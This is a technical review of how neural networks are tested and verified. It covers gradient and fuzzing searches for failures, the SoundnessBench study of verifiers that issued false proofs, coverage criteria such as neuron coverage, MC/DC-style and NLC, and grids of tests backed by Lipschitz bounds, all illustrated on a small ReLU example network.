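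A tester who knows a limit on the weights could rule out g with enough tests, since g may need enormous weights. But the bumps in Berner and colleagues' proof show that the number of tests needed can be impractically large. Suppose f is the network that returns 1 everywhere, under their limits for 15 inputs. For any set of up to 10¹³⁰ tests, another network within the same limits returns 1 on all of them and 0 or less somewhere else. The practical alternative is to read the weights. In this f they are all 0 except for the constant added at the end, which is enough to show that f returns 1 everywhere without running any tests.

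### Searching for a failure

Directed search uses the result of each test to choose the next input. The most common kind uses the gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes with each input coordinate. The search starts at some input in the region, moves each coordinate a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, brings back any coordinate that has left the region, and repeats. This is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Since the result depends on the starting point, testers usually restart the search many times from random inputs.

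Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, does not need gradients. A fuzzer randomly changes existing inputs, runs the network on them, keeps the ones that lead to new behavior, and changes those again. ACT, one of the tools Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition, makes and checks many such changes in parallel.

Directing the search can uncover many more counterexamples. One benchmark in the 2025 competition contained 1,080 boxes around numerical representations of sentences, and the task was to prove that every point in a box gets the same label or to find a point that doesn't. NNV, which begins with a fixed number of simulations, reported counterexamples in 176 boxes, while α,β-CROWN, which uses PGD to search for them, reported counterexamples in 647. The tools also differ in other ways, including speed, so the search method may not explain the entire gap.

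Gradient search can get stuck on the c = 40 network. Wherever the sum is below 4.95, the output is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the search has no direction. Only one random start in 384 million lands where the output slopes, and from there the search goes straight to the corner. A billion starts therefore have a 93% chance of finding a failure, compared with 7.8% for a billion plain tests. A search that tries to increase the number inside the ReLU, instead of lowering the output, reaches the corner from any starting point, because that number rises with every input throughout the domain.

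An unsuccessful search does not give a bound of 3/n on the failure rate, because the search does not draw its inputs from a fixed distribution. If n random, independent restarts find no failure, 3/n does bound the probability that one more restart would find one. But that probability depends on the search method as much as on the network, and is a poor guide to how often the network will fail in service.

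### Failures that strong search missed

Judging how informative an unsuccessful search is requires networks with known failures. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built 26 small networks with between 10 and 75 inputs. Each property requires the label to stay the same throughout a box around a given input. The researchers planted ten counterexamples in each network, 260 in all, and then attacked the boxes with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several search strategies. These searches found nothing in 206 of the 260 cases, and the researchers kept only those.

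The benchmark also includes 260 ordinary properties with no planted counterexample, and the same searches found none there. Verifiers proved some of these properties, so the searches gave the same result for properties that are true and for 206 that are known to be false. This shows that five million search steps can miss a failure in a box with only ten dimensions. It doesn't show how often strong search misses failures in ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues trained theirs to hide them.

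For two of the networks, the researchers estimated how far the counterexamples lie from the nearest correctly classified input, measured by the largest change in any coordinate. The distances averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073, while the boxes extend 0.5 and 0.2 from their centers. The first network has 25 inputs, so if its failures filled only a cube extending 0.00026 in each direction, they would occupy about one part in 10⁸² of the box. The actual failure sets may stretch much further in other directions, and the researchers did not measure their volume.

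### What verifiers did with the hidden failures

*SoundnessBench* is mainly meant to test verifiers. In competitions, tools usually expose each other's false proofs by finding counterexamples, but this check fails when a counterexample is too hard to find. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

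Zhou and colleagues ran several verifiers on the 206 false properties, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The table shows how many each tool declared proved. Where it gives two numbers, they are for two ways of splitting a problem into cases.

| Verifier | Average-pooling networks (20 false properties) | Tanh networks (18) | Vision transformers (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 or 7 | 0 | 0 |
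| NeuralSAT | 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

None of the tools gave a false proof for the remaining networks. However, PyRAT and both versions of Marabou also failed to prove any of the ordinary properties of the average-pooling networks, so their lack of false proofs on those networks is little evidence that they are reliable.

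α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT went wrong for the same reason. Both compute their limits with a software library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces each patch with its average. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and when it moved by a different amount, the library returned incorrect limits without any warning. Its developers have since fixed this. Anyone who had compared the two verifiers would have found them in agreement on many of these false proofs, so a second verifier is a much better check if it doesn't share code with the first. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, but the exact cause is unknown.

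Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found the hidden counterexamples to all 50 *SoundnessBench* properties in the 2025 competition. Huan Zhang, who advises the α,β-CROWN team, also co-created the benchmark. On the same properties, NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs and CORA, another verifier, claimed 18. Under the exact check of counterexamples, both tools received points for these claims and no penalty.

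Ordinary tests can also catch faulty verifiers. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the actual values with the limits the verifier computed for the region. A single value outside those limits reveals a bug in the verifier, even if the property is true.

A verifier can pass *SoundnessBench* and still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues introduced a fault into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that made them randomly discard a share of the cases they had to prove, then ran them on four of the networks. The benchmark detected the fault only when that share reached 38% to 45%, depending on the tool and the network, so a verifier that skipped 30% of its cases would have passed on those four networks.

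## Coverage measures borrowed from software testing

A tester may not know which parts of a network's behavior the tests have reached, even after a billion passed tests or a long search that found nothing. Software engineers measure this with coverage criteria. For an ordinary program, *statement coverage* is the percentage of statements that the tests have run at least once, and *path coverage* is the percentage of routes from the program's entry to its exit that they have followed. Since 2017, researchers have adapted such measures to neural networks. A low score reveals a gap in the tests, but a full score shows only that some test has reached each item the measure counts. On the c = 40 network, most of these measures can reach 100% while every test passes.

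### When passed tests imply correctness

*Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) gives two properties that a criterion for choosing tests needs if passing them is to imply that the program is correct. A criterion is *reliable* for a program if the program either passes every test set that meets the criterion or fails every one. It is *valid* if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one test set that meets the criterion reveals it.

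Suppose a program passes a test set that meets a reliable and valid criterion. If the program had an error, it would fail some test set that meets the criterion, because the criterion is valid. But because the criterion is also reliable, the program either passes every such set or fails every one. It has already passed one, so it passes them all and has no error.

Either property alone is easy to get. For the c = 40 network, the rule "include at least one test with all five inputs above 0.95" is valid because it allows the tester to choose the corner, but it isn't reliable because a test with every input at 0.96 also meets it and passes. Every test allowed by the rule "use only tests with x₁ at most 0.95" passes, so that rule is reliable but not valid. Zhu, Hall and May (1997) note in their survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, that a criterion always has at least one of the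 properties for any given program. If it isn't valid, no permitted test set can fail, so all of them agree and the criterion is reliable.

Zhu and colleagues cite a 1976 result by Howden that no computable criterion has both properties for programs in general. ReLU networks are a simpler class of programs, and for them, testing the corners of every linear region (a set of inputs on which the same ReLUs are active) can amount to a proof.

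Most practical criteria divide the inputs into classes and require at least one test from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class *homogeneous* if its members either all pass or all fail. If every class is homogeneous, one test per class is enough, as Wayne noted. If a class mixes passes and failures, the test may use an input that passes and miss the failures, and dividing the other classes more finely won't help.

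Hamlet and Taylor illustrate the difficulty with a program that classifies triangles by their side lengths. A test with an equilateral triangle may pass even though the program also prints "equilateral" for some isosceles triangle. Ruling that out requires a proof that the program never labels an isosceles triangle equilateral. Ruling out every such mismatch proves the program correct, so the tests add nothing. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that perfect classes are useless for testing.

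That is slightly too pessimistic for neural networks. In the example, one can prove that the ReLU stays at 0 whenever x₁ is at most 0.95, so the output is constant there. The proof doesn't require knowing the constant, which can then be found with a single test.

If nobody has proved that the classes are homogeneous, one test from each is a small sample. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that one test from each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25.

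### Neuron coverage and its refinements

Statement coverage is of little use for a neural network, because the program that runs it executes practically the same lines for every input. Inputs differ in which neurons they activate, where a neuron is a unit of a layer that computes a weighted sum and applies a function such as ReLU. Pei and colleagues therefore introduced *neuron coverage* in *DeepXplore* (2017), defined as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

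A neuron coverage figure means little without its threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small illustration in which the same input covers 67% of six neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. The paper also rescales the outputs in each layer to between 0 and 1, so whether a neuron counts as covered depends on the others in its layer. The example network in this report has only one ReLU, so the calculations use its raw output and a threshold of 0.

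Two tests fully cover the c = 40 network. When every input is 0, the ReLU is off and the output is 1. When every input is 0.992, the sum is 4.96, the ReLU returns 0.01 and the output is 0.6. Both tests pass, and together they put the ReLU in both of its states, which is more than neuron coverage requires.

Later criteria also measure how strongly each neuron responds, usually relative to the training data. The table takes its definitions from the review in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) and assumes that the ReLU's output ranged from 0 to 0.01 on the training data.

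| Criterion | What it counts | Tests on the c = 40 network |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage, with k = 10 | Tenths of each neuron's training range that some test has reached | Ten tests with sums between 4.95 and 4.96 cover all tenths, with outputs from 0.6 to 1 |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons that some test has pushed above their training range | One test with every input at 0.994 is enough, with output 0.2 |
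| Boundary coverage | Both ends of each neuron's training range that some test has passed | The same test reaches 50%, the most possible, because a ReLU never returns less than 0 |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that some test has put among the k most active in their layer | Any test is enough, because the layer has one neuron |

All these tests pass. The result changes if the tester calculates the ReLU's range over the whole domain from the weights, instead of estimating it from a sample, and divides that range, 0 to 0.05. Even with k = 2, full coverage then requires a test that puts the ReLU's output in the upper half, from 0.025 to 0.05. Every such input fails, so a criterion that looked weak is certain to reveal the failure.

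This works only because the example network's failure depends on a single neuron. Another network might take two inputs between 0 and 1 and return 1.5 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Ten tests in which the inputs add up to 1, such as 0.05 and 0.95, or 0.15 and 0.85, cover every tenth of each neuron's full range. The output is 0.5 in all ten tests, but it is −0.5 when both inputs are 1. Coverage measured one neuron at a time cannot show that no test made both neurons large together.

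### Criteria modeled on MC/DC

Aviation has a stricter rule for its most critical software, called modified condition/decision coverage or MC/DC. Each condition in a decision must be seen to change the outcome by itself. For the decision "(A or B) and C", four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
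| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in A, tests 3 and 4 only in B, and tests 1 and 4 only in C. The decision changes within each pair.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts this to neural networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Its *sign-sign coverage* counts pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two tests cover a pair if, from one test to the other, the earlier neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the later neuron switches too. In *value-sign coverage*, no neuron in the earlier layer switches, but one changes its value by an amount that the developer considers significant, and the later neuron switches. Two more criteria require a significant change in the later neuron's value. The definitions also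 allow groups of neurons in place of single ones.

Full coverage proves that each listed influence occurs for at least one pair of inputs in the domain, but not that the later neuron responds correctly everywhere. On the c = 40 network, the tests at 0 and 0.992 achieve full value-sign coverage between the inputs and the ReLU, because all five inputs change and the ReLU switches on. They also cover the link from the ReLU to the output if a change of 0.3 in the output counts as significant.

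Sign-sign coverage gives a different result if the output counts as a neuron with two states, positive and negative. The tests must then include a negative output, which is a counterexample. With c = 10, no input has a negative output, so full coverage is impossible. Without a proof, a tester who has failed to cover this last pair can't tell whether the network is safe or the search was too weak.

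Sun and colleagues wanted a coverage criterion that was neither too easy nor too hard to meet. They observe that neuron coverage is too weak, because a few inputs from the training data can reach 100%. A much stronger criterion is to cover every cell of a grid that is fine enough for the network's Lipschitz constant. This can prove a property, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

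### Combinations of input ranges

*Combinatorial coverage* applies to the inputs and needs no access to the neurons. The tester splits each input into ranges, and *t-way coverage* requires every combination of ranges for any t inputs to appear in at least one test. With five inputs and ten ranges each, 2-way coverage involves 1,000 combinations, and each test covers ten of them. Covering every combination of all five inputs would take 100,000 tests. Testers who rely on this saving assume that a failure depends on only a few inputs at a time.

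Suppose the tester splits each of the five inputs of the c = 40 network at 0.95 into "low" and "high", which gives 32 boxes, and runs one test from each of the 16 boxes with an even number of high inputs. These 16 tests achieve full 4-way coverage, because for any combination of low and high on any four inputs, exactly one choice for the fifth makes the number of high inputs even. The tests therefore cover each of the 80 four-input combinations exactly once.

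Each of the 16 tests has at least one low input, so they all lie in the five regions proved in the first section and pass. No 4-way criterion can guarantee a test that finds the failure, because the failure needs all five inputs to be high. The 16 boxes with an odd number of high inputs also give full 4-way coverage, and they include the all-high box, so two test sets with full coverage can differ in whether they can find the failure.

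For 5-way coverage, the tester uses all 32 boxes. The all-high box is the cube that the five proofs left uncovered, so one uniform test in it finds the failure with probability 1/3,840. A tester who uses the extreme values 0 and 1 instead of random points from each range tests the corner and is certain to find the failure. This works here because the network's output is lowest at a corner of the domain. In the earlier network that returns the distance from x to 0.5, the extreme values miss the only failure.

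A chance of 1/3,840 is small, but it is 100,000 times the chance that 32 uniform random tests over the whole domain would find the failure. The advantage comes from splitting each input at 0.95. If the tester splits each input at 0.5 instead, one test per box does no better than 32 random tests.

This matches what Hamlet and Taylor found in simulations of ordinary programs. When they varied a model by Duran and Ntafos, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as testing by classes, and in one case 32 random tests did as well as testing by 25 classes. Testing by classes had a clear advantage only when the tester sampled more heavily where failures were likely. A few classes with high failure rates were more useful than many nearly homogeneous ones.

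Some researchers apply combinatorial coverage to neurons, which addresses the weakness of counting them one by one. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) describes one such approach, which covered only pairs and ran into difficulty with large networks. Even the c = 40 network shows that covering all combinations of neuron states is not enough by itself. Its one ReLU has two states, and the two earlier tests cover both.

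### Operating conditions and their frequencies

Testers divide up camera images by conditions such as the weather, the time of day and the objects present, because dividing them by ranges of individual pixels is not helpful. These conditions describe the operational design domain, the setting in which the system has to work. Testers count which conditions, or which combinations of them, the tests include. Cheng and colleagues also propose giving the conditions weights. Full coverage proves that the network passed at least one test in each listed combination. But a combination such as rain at night still contains an enormous number of different images, and the list may leave out a condition that matters.

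In the example, the operating conditions could be "low" and "high" for each sensor, with the same coverage results as before. But with operating conditions, it also matters how often each one occurs. Suppose all five readings are high together 1% of the time in service and are spread evenly within the all-high box. The c = 40 network then fails once in 384,000 inputs. A set with one test per box doesn't reflect that frequency and is unlikely to find the failure. About 1.2 million tests drawn in the proportions seen in service have a 95% chance of finding it.

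Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report from the German company ITPower Solutions, centers his method on how often each kind of input occurs. He imagines an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers covered cats and dogs equally completely, so coverage does not determine which accuracy applies in service.

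Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to a structured list of everything that can occur in the operating domain. The modeler enters how often each feature occurs by itself and describes how features depend on each other, for instance that warm weather is more common in summer. Algorithms then compute the probabilities of all combinations, which are too numerous to enter and maintain by hand. Testers can use this model to draw representative cases, calculate how many they need for a required accuracy and confidence level, and reweight old results. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modeling on obstacle detection for automatic trains.

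Wiesbrock regards combinatorial selection without frequencies as invalid for evaluating a system whose errors are statistical. He is right about accuracy claims, as the cats and dogs example shows. Frequencies don't help with a claim about every input, and the bounds from the previous section apply to his method as well. The frequencies also depend on the model. If someone models the five agreeing sensors from that section as independent, the calculated failure rate will be far too low. Wiesbrock's dependencies are meant to prevent this mistake, but somebody has to know about the dependency and enter it.

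### Do higher scores find more failures?

None of these scores proves correctness, but they could be useful if test sets with higher coverage found more failures. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) gives the usual argument by analogy with software. Tests that run more of a program's statements are more likely to run a faulty one, and in a network, neuron activity takes the place of statements.

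A fault in a program often sits in one statement, so running that statement may expose it. The analogy is weaker for the c = 40 network, where no single neuron or weight is wrong by itself. The network fails when a weight that is too large combines with five high inputs, so a test can use the weight without exposing the failure.

Early experiments supported these measures. Harel-Canada and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that neuron coverage is correlated with finding defects. They also mention DeepGauge, a study in which adding adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) to a test set raised most of its coverage scores. Sun and colleagues used adversarial examples as their measure of bugs, and generated them with tests guided by their own criteria.

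*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued from preliminary experiments that the failures credited to high coverage were more likely due to a search already aimed at adversarial examples. Adversarial examples appeared throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse there. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title.

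The largest of these experiments is by Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020). They took two standard attack algorithms, one of them PGD, and added a term that rewards spreading activity across a layer's neurons, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the settings, they generated 2,095 test sets, containing more than 200,000 images in all, for eight networks that classify digits, classify small photographs or steer a car. They then checked how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test set.

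| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the predictions spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These numbers are evidence against generating tests by maximizing neuron coverage, but weaker evidence against using coverage to judge tests from another source. The added term and the attack must share the same small changes to the image, so a drop in successful attacks may partly reflect that conflict. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, but they stress that they found a lack of correlation and don't claim that the measure is useless.

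Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, asked whether coverage and network quality rise together. They retrained networks on tests from DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the coverage scores rose without a corresponding rise in quality, and DeepHunter was less effective than PGD. The comparison with PGD seems the most relevant for a tester with limited time, because PGD uses the margin directly and coverage is at best a substitute for it.

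Almost all of this evidence concerns adversarial examples for image classifiers, so it doesn't settle how well coverage works for other kinds of failure, such as a controller giving the wrong advice in a rare situation.

### Newer criteria and the objections to them

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed *Neural Coverage*, or NLC, to avoid the crude thresholds of older measures. NLC measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary over the tests, and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides by m². The network's score is the sum over its layers. NLC did better than earlier criteria in its creators' experiments.

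In a paper presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, Kim and colleagues argue that NLC isn't really a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with values 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, even though the larger set covers more. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final score is 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first and 100 if 10 and −10 do. In experiments with real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

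On the c = 40 network, the unmodified score can rank a test set that misses the failure above one that finds it. The tests at 0 and 0.992 miss the failure and give the ReLU the values 0 and 0.01, with a variance of 0.000025. A set of 1,000 tests, made up of the corner and 999 inputs that leave the ReLU off, finds the failure but has a variance of about 0.0000025, a tenth as large.

NLC also has no upper limit, so a score can't be read as a percentage or used to decide when to stop testing. According to Kim and colleagues, Yuan's group had already argued that coverage of a neural network isn't comparable to coverage of a program, and that developers should just make the score as high as they can. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC may be useful for guiding a program that generates tests. They also object that Yuan's group compared the criteria by assuming that a more diverse test set must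 have higher coverage. They note that older criteria based on thresholds avoid the problems with order and shrinking scores, because a neuron that has counted as covered stays covered.

Other criteria don't count neurons. *Surprise adequacy* measures how far a test's pattern of neuron outputs lies from the patterns in the training data. If the training data never switch on the ReLU in the example, an input that switches it on stands out. *Input domain coverage* trains a second network to compress inputs into a few numbers and applies combinatorial coverage to those. Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with finding faults and complements the neuron-based measures. However, its classes come from a trained network and aren't guaranteed to be homogeneous.

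Researchers have begun to apply the older coverage measures to language models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the measures by how finely they divide a neuron's behavior and by how much memory and computation they need, to select those that are still feasible for models this large.

### What coverage measures are good for

Defenders of coverage mostly want to use it to direct tests and examine a network, and the objections above largely don't apply to those uses. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) present DNNCov, a tool that measures six of these criteria and produces a report on the network's internals. They tried it on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network used in autonomous systems. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam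 and Heimdahl point out that measures based on a network's structure are burdensome when developers keep retraining it, and that tests give more assurance when developers combine these measures with others that don't depend on the structure.

Coverage can also guide a fuzzer. *TensorFuzz* (2018) keeps a mutated input if it produces neuron outputs far enough from those of all earlier inputs, and Marijan and Gotlieb report that it outperformed random testing. Even Hamlet and Taylor call testing by classes an essential part of software development. It is good at exposing cases the programmer forgot, and only this kind of testing can target a catastrophic failure too rare to appear in normal use. They suggest defining the classes by suspicion, for example by focusing tests on the parts that have failed before or that make a designer uneasy.

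The example network shows that a low coverage score can be useful. After 100 million uniform tests of the c = 40 network, there is a 77% chance that the ReLU has never been on. In that case, a log of passes and failures would show only 100 million passes, while a coverage report would show that the tests never used the network's only ReLU and so contain no information about the weight c. The tester would then know to aim the search at the ReLU instead of the output.

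A neuron may also be uncovered because no input can switch it on. If the threshold in the example were 5 instead of 4.95, the coverage would stay at 0% however long the tester searched, because the sum can never exceed 5. Calculating this maximum also proves that the output is 1 throughout the domain.

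## Finite sets of tests that amount to a proof

A finite set of tests can prove a property for every input in a domain if something rules out a worse output between the tested inputs. A limit on how fast the output can change does this, and so does knowing where all the network's kinks are. If the domain is finite, the tester can try every input. In each case the tester relies on a fact that the test results don't supply, and the number of tests can grow very quickly with the number of input variables.

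### A grid of tests and a limit on the slope

Suppose a tester knows a Lipschitz constant L for the margin, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. The tester divides the domain into equal cells with sides of length w and tests the center of each one. Any input x lies in some cell, at most w/2 from its center z, so the margin at x is at least

(margin at z) − L × w/2.

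If the margin at every center is greater than L × w/2, this number is positive for every x, and the property holds on the whole domain.

For the example network with c = 10, L is 50. With k cells along each side of the domain, the half-width is 1/(2k), so the margin at every center must exceed 25/k. The output never exceeds 1, so k must be at least 26. Even in the cell at the corner (1,1,1,1,1), where each input at the center is about 0.981, the inputs sum to 4.904, which is too low to switch on the ReLU. All 26⁵ = 11,881,376 tests therefore return 1, which exceeds the required 0.962 and proves the property. At a million tests a second, a computer can run them all in about 12 seconds.

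The c = 40 network also returns 1 at every one of these points, so only the bound on L distinguishes this failing network from the safe one. An engineer who reused L = 50 for the c = 40 network would wrongly certify it after nearly 12 million correct test results.

| c | L | Cells per side | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 26 | 11,881,376 | All return 1, which proves the property |
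| 20 | 100 | No number is enough | – | All pass, but never by enough |
| 40 | 200 | 101 | 10,510,100,501 | One test fails |

With its own constant of 200, the c = 40 network needs 101 cells per side. The network then outputs −0.0099 at the cell center nearest the corner. Testing on this grid was certain to find a failure, because the output is −1 at the corner and can rise by at most 0.9901 over half a cell's width.

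With c = 20, every center needs a margin above 50/k. With up to 50 cells per side, all the centers return 1, but 50/k is at least 1. With more cells, the center nearest the corner returns exactly 50/k, which is still not enough. However finely the tester divides the grid, every test passes, but the tests never prove the property or find the one input that violates it.

If the lowest margin at any center is m, each side must be divided into more than L/(2m) cells, and the number of tests is the number of cells per side raised to the power of the number of inputs. With 20 inputs instead of five, 26 cells per side would require about 2 × 10²⁸ tests. Sun and colleagues note that full coverage of this kind is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can achieve it efficiently in every case.

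### How to find a valid L

The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' constants. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of A and the next by at most B, the two together stretch them by at most A × B. In the example the product is 5c, which is exact, but the bound can be far too high when neurons' outputs cancel. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always returns 0, yet its layers have constants of 1 and 2, which give a bound of 2.

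*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) measured this looseness, using straight-line distance, on networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. Its improved bound accounts for how closely the ReLUs between each pair of neighboring layers can align the direction one layer stretches most with the direction the next stretches most.

| Layers | Product bound | Improved bound | Largest slope found by grid search | Estimate from the data |
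|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 10.0 |

The slope from grid search is a lower limit on L, but with only two inputs it should be close to the true value. For the ten-layer network, the product bound is 1,126 times the grid-search slope. A tester who used the product bound would need 1,126 times as many cells per side, or about 1.3 million times as many tests. With five inputs, the same ratio would multiply the number of tests by 1.8 × 10¹⁵. For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product bound of 36 million, and their improved method reduced it only to about 5 million.

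Small errors in the constants of individual layers also multiply. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects the published constant for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that some networks use in place of ReLU, from 1 to the exact value of 1/4. A bound that uses 1 is still valid, but over three sigmoid layers it makes L 64 times too large, and a network with five inputs then needs about a billion times as many tests.

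Semidefinite programs, a type of convex optimization over matrices, can give tighter bounds by treating the layers together. When the input to a ReLU changes, its output changes by between 0 and 1 times as much. The program computes the smallest L that can be proved by applying this fact to all the neurons at once. The matrices grow with the number of neurons, so the computation needed rises quickly with network size.

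Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, but Jordan and Dimakis (2020) do it for small networks in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*. They give each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. They then find the steepest slope in a region using mixed-integer programming, an optimization method for problems with such variables. The running time is exponential in the worst case, but stopping the program early still gives a valid upper bound. They also show that, under a standard conjecture about computation, no fast algorithm can guarantee a good approximation for every ReLU network.

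Jordan and Dimakis compute L for a chosen region, where it may be much smaller than for the whole domain. In the example, L is 0 in each of the five regions proved in the first section, so one test per region is enough. In the remaining cube at the corner, L is 50 for c = 10. Halving the cube in each direction gives 32 cells with a half-width of 0.0125, so each center needs a margin above 0.625. Each has a margin of 1. This proof takes 37 tests instead of nearly 12 million.

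Designers can also build a network to have a small L. Luo and colleagues describe ways to construct layers whose weights never increase straight-line distances. A network made of such layers and ReLUs has an L of at most 1. If it has five inputs between 0 and 1 and a margin of at least 0.1 at every center, 12 cells per side are enough, which requires 248,832 tests. However, the restriction limits which functions the network can compute.

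### Why sampled slopes are not enough

Running the network on many inputs and recording the steepest slope gives only a lower limit on L, and the proof needs an upper limit. Scaman and Virmaux's estimates from the data are all below the slopes their grid search found, and for the ten-layer network the estimate is too low by at least 40%.

On the c = 40 network, a million random inputs have a 99.7% chance of never switching on the ReLU. The measured slope is then 0, and with L = 0 a single passed test would seem to certify the whole domain. This network fails where it is steep, so a sample that misses the failure is likely to miss the evidence that L is large. Multiplying the measured slope by a safety factor doesn't help, because the result is still 0.

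Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, gives a more careful estimate by extrapolating from the steepest slopes in many samples. Huang and colleagues class this approach among those with statistical guarantees, which they separate from guarantees that require a mathematical proof. A grid built on such an estimate is subject to the same uncertainty, even if every test passes by a wide margin.

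### A search that becomes exhaustive

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presents a search for misclassified images that can in principle end in a proof. The paper describes the search as a game in which one player chooses a noticeable feature of the image, and the other chooses pixels and raises or lowers them by a fixed step τ. A program explores the possible moves and favors those that have led to misclassified images close to the original.

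These moves can reach every image that differs from the original by a whole number of steps in each pixel value. A completed search therefore checks all of these grid images within the chosen distance. If the steps are also small enough that no misclassified image can lie between correctly classified grid images, a completed search that finds no misclassified image proves that none exists within that distance.

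The difficulty is deciding how small τ must be. Wicker and colleagues require it to be at most 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is a Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the smallest change in the network's confidence when its predicted class changes. They suggest computing ℓ with guarantees or estimating it from the training and test images. But in a continuous domain, two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close, so the true ℓ of a continuous network is 0. An estimate above 0 results only from the gaps between the sampled images.

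Their theorem also measures distance as the sum of the changes in all coordinates, but it allows only τ/2 around each grid image. With n coordinates, an input in the middle of a cell is nτ/2 from the nearest grid image. Because of this mismatch, the theorem would wrongly certify the c = 40 network in the example. The network's constant for that distance is 40, so 21 cells per side would seem enough because 40/42 is less than 1. The network returns 1 at all 4,084,101 centers but still fails at the corner.

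Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) removed both problems in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They use half the diagonal of a cell, measured in the same distance as the Lipschitz constant, and replace the single ℓ with the actual gap between class scores at each grid image, which gives the grid proof above for a classifier.

A complete search is infeasible for images. Wicker and colleagues estimate that there are 1,000²⁰ game states for the small images in standard collections and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for larger ones. In practice, they stop when the search has not improved its best result for a set number of rounds. Their experiments also set pixels directly to their highest or lowest values instead of moving through the grid.

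Used this way, the method is a fast search. On traffic-light images with 37,632 values each, it changed the label by altering fewer than five values on average, in about 0.3 seconds per image. If it stops early without finding anything, the result is no stronger than that of any other unsuccessful search.

### Testing the corners of every linear region

A tester who can read the weights may not need L, because a ReLU network is an affine function within each of its linear regions. If the domain is a box, each region is a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, or vertices. The value of an affine function at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the vertices, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. So if the margin is positive at every vertex of every region, it is positive throughout the box.

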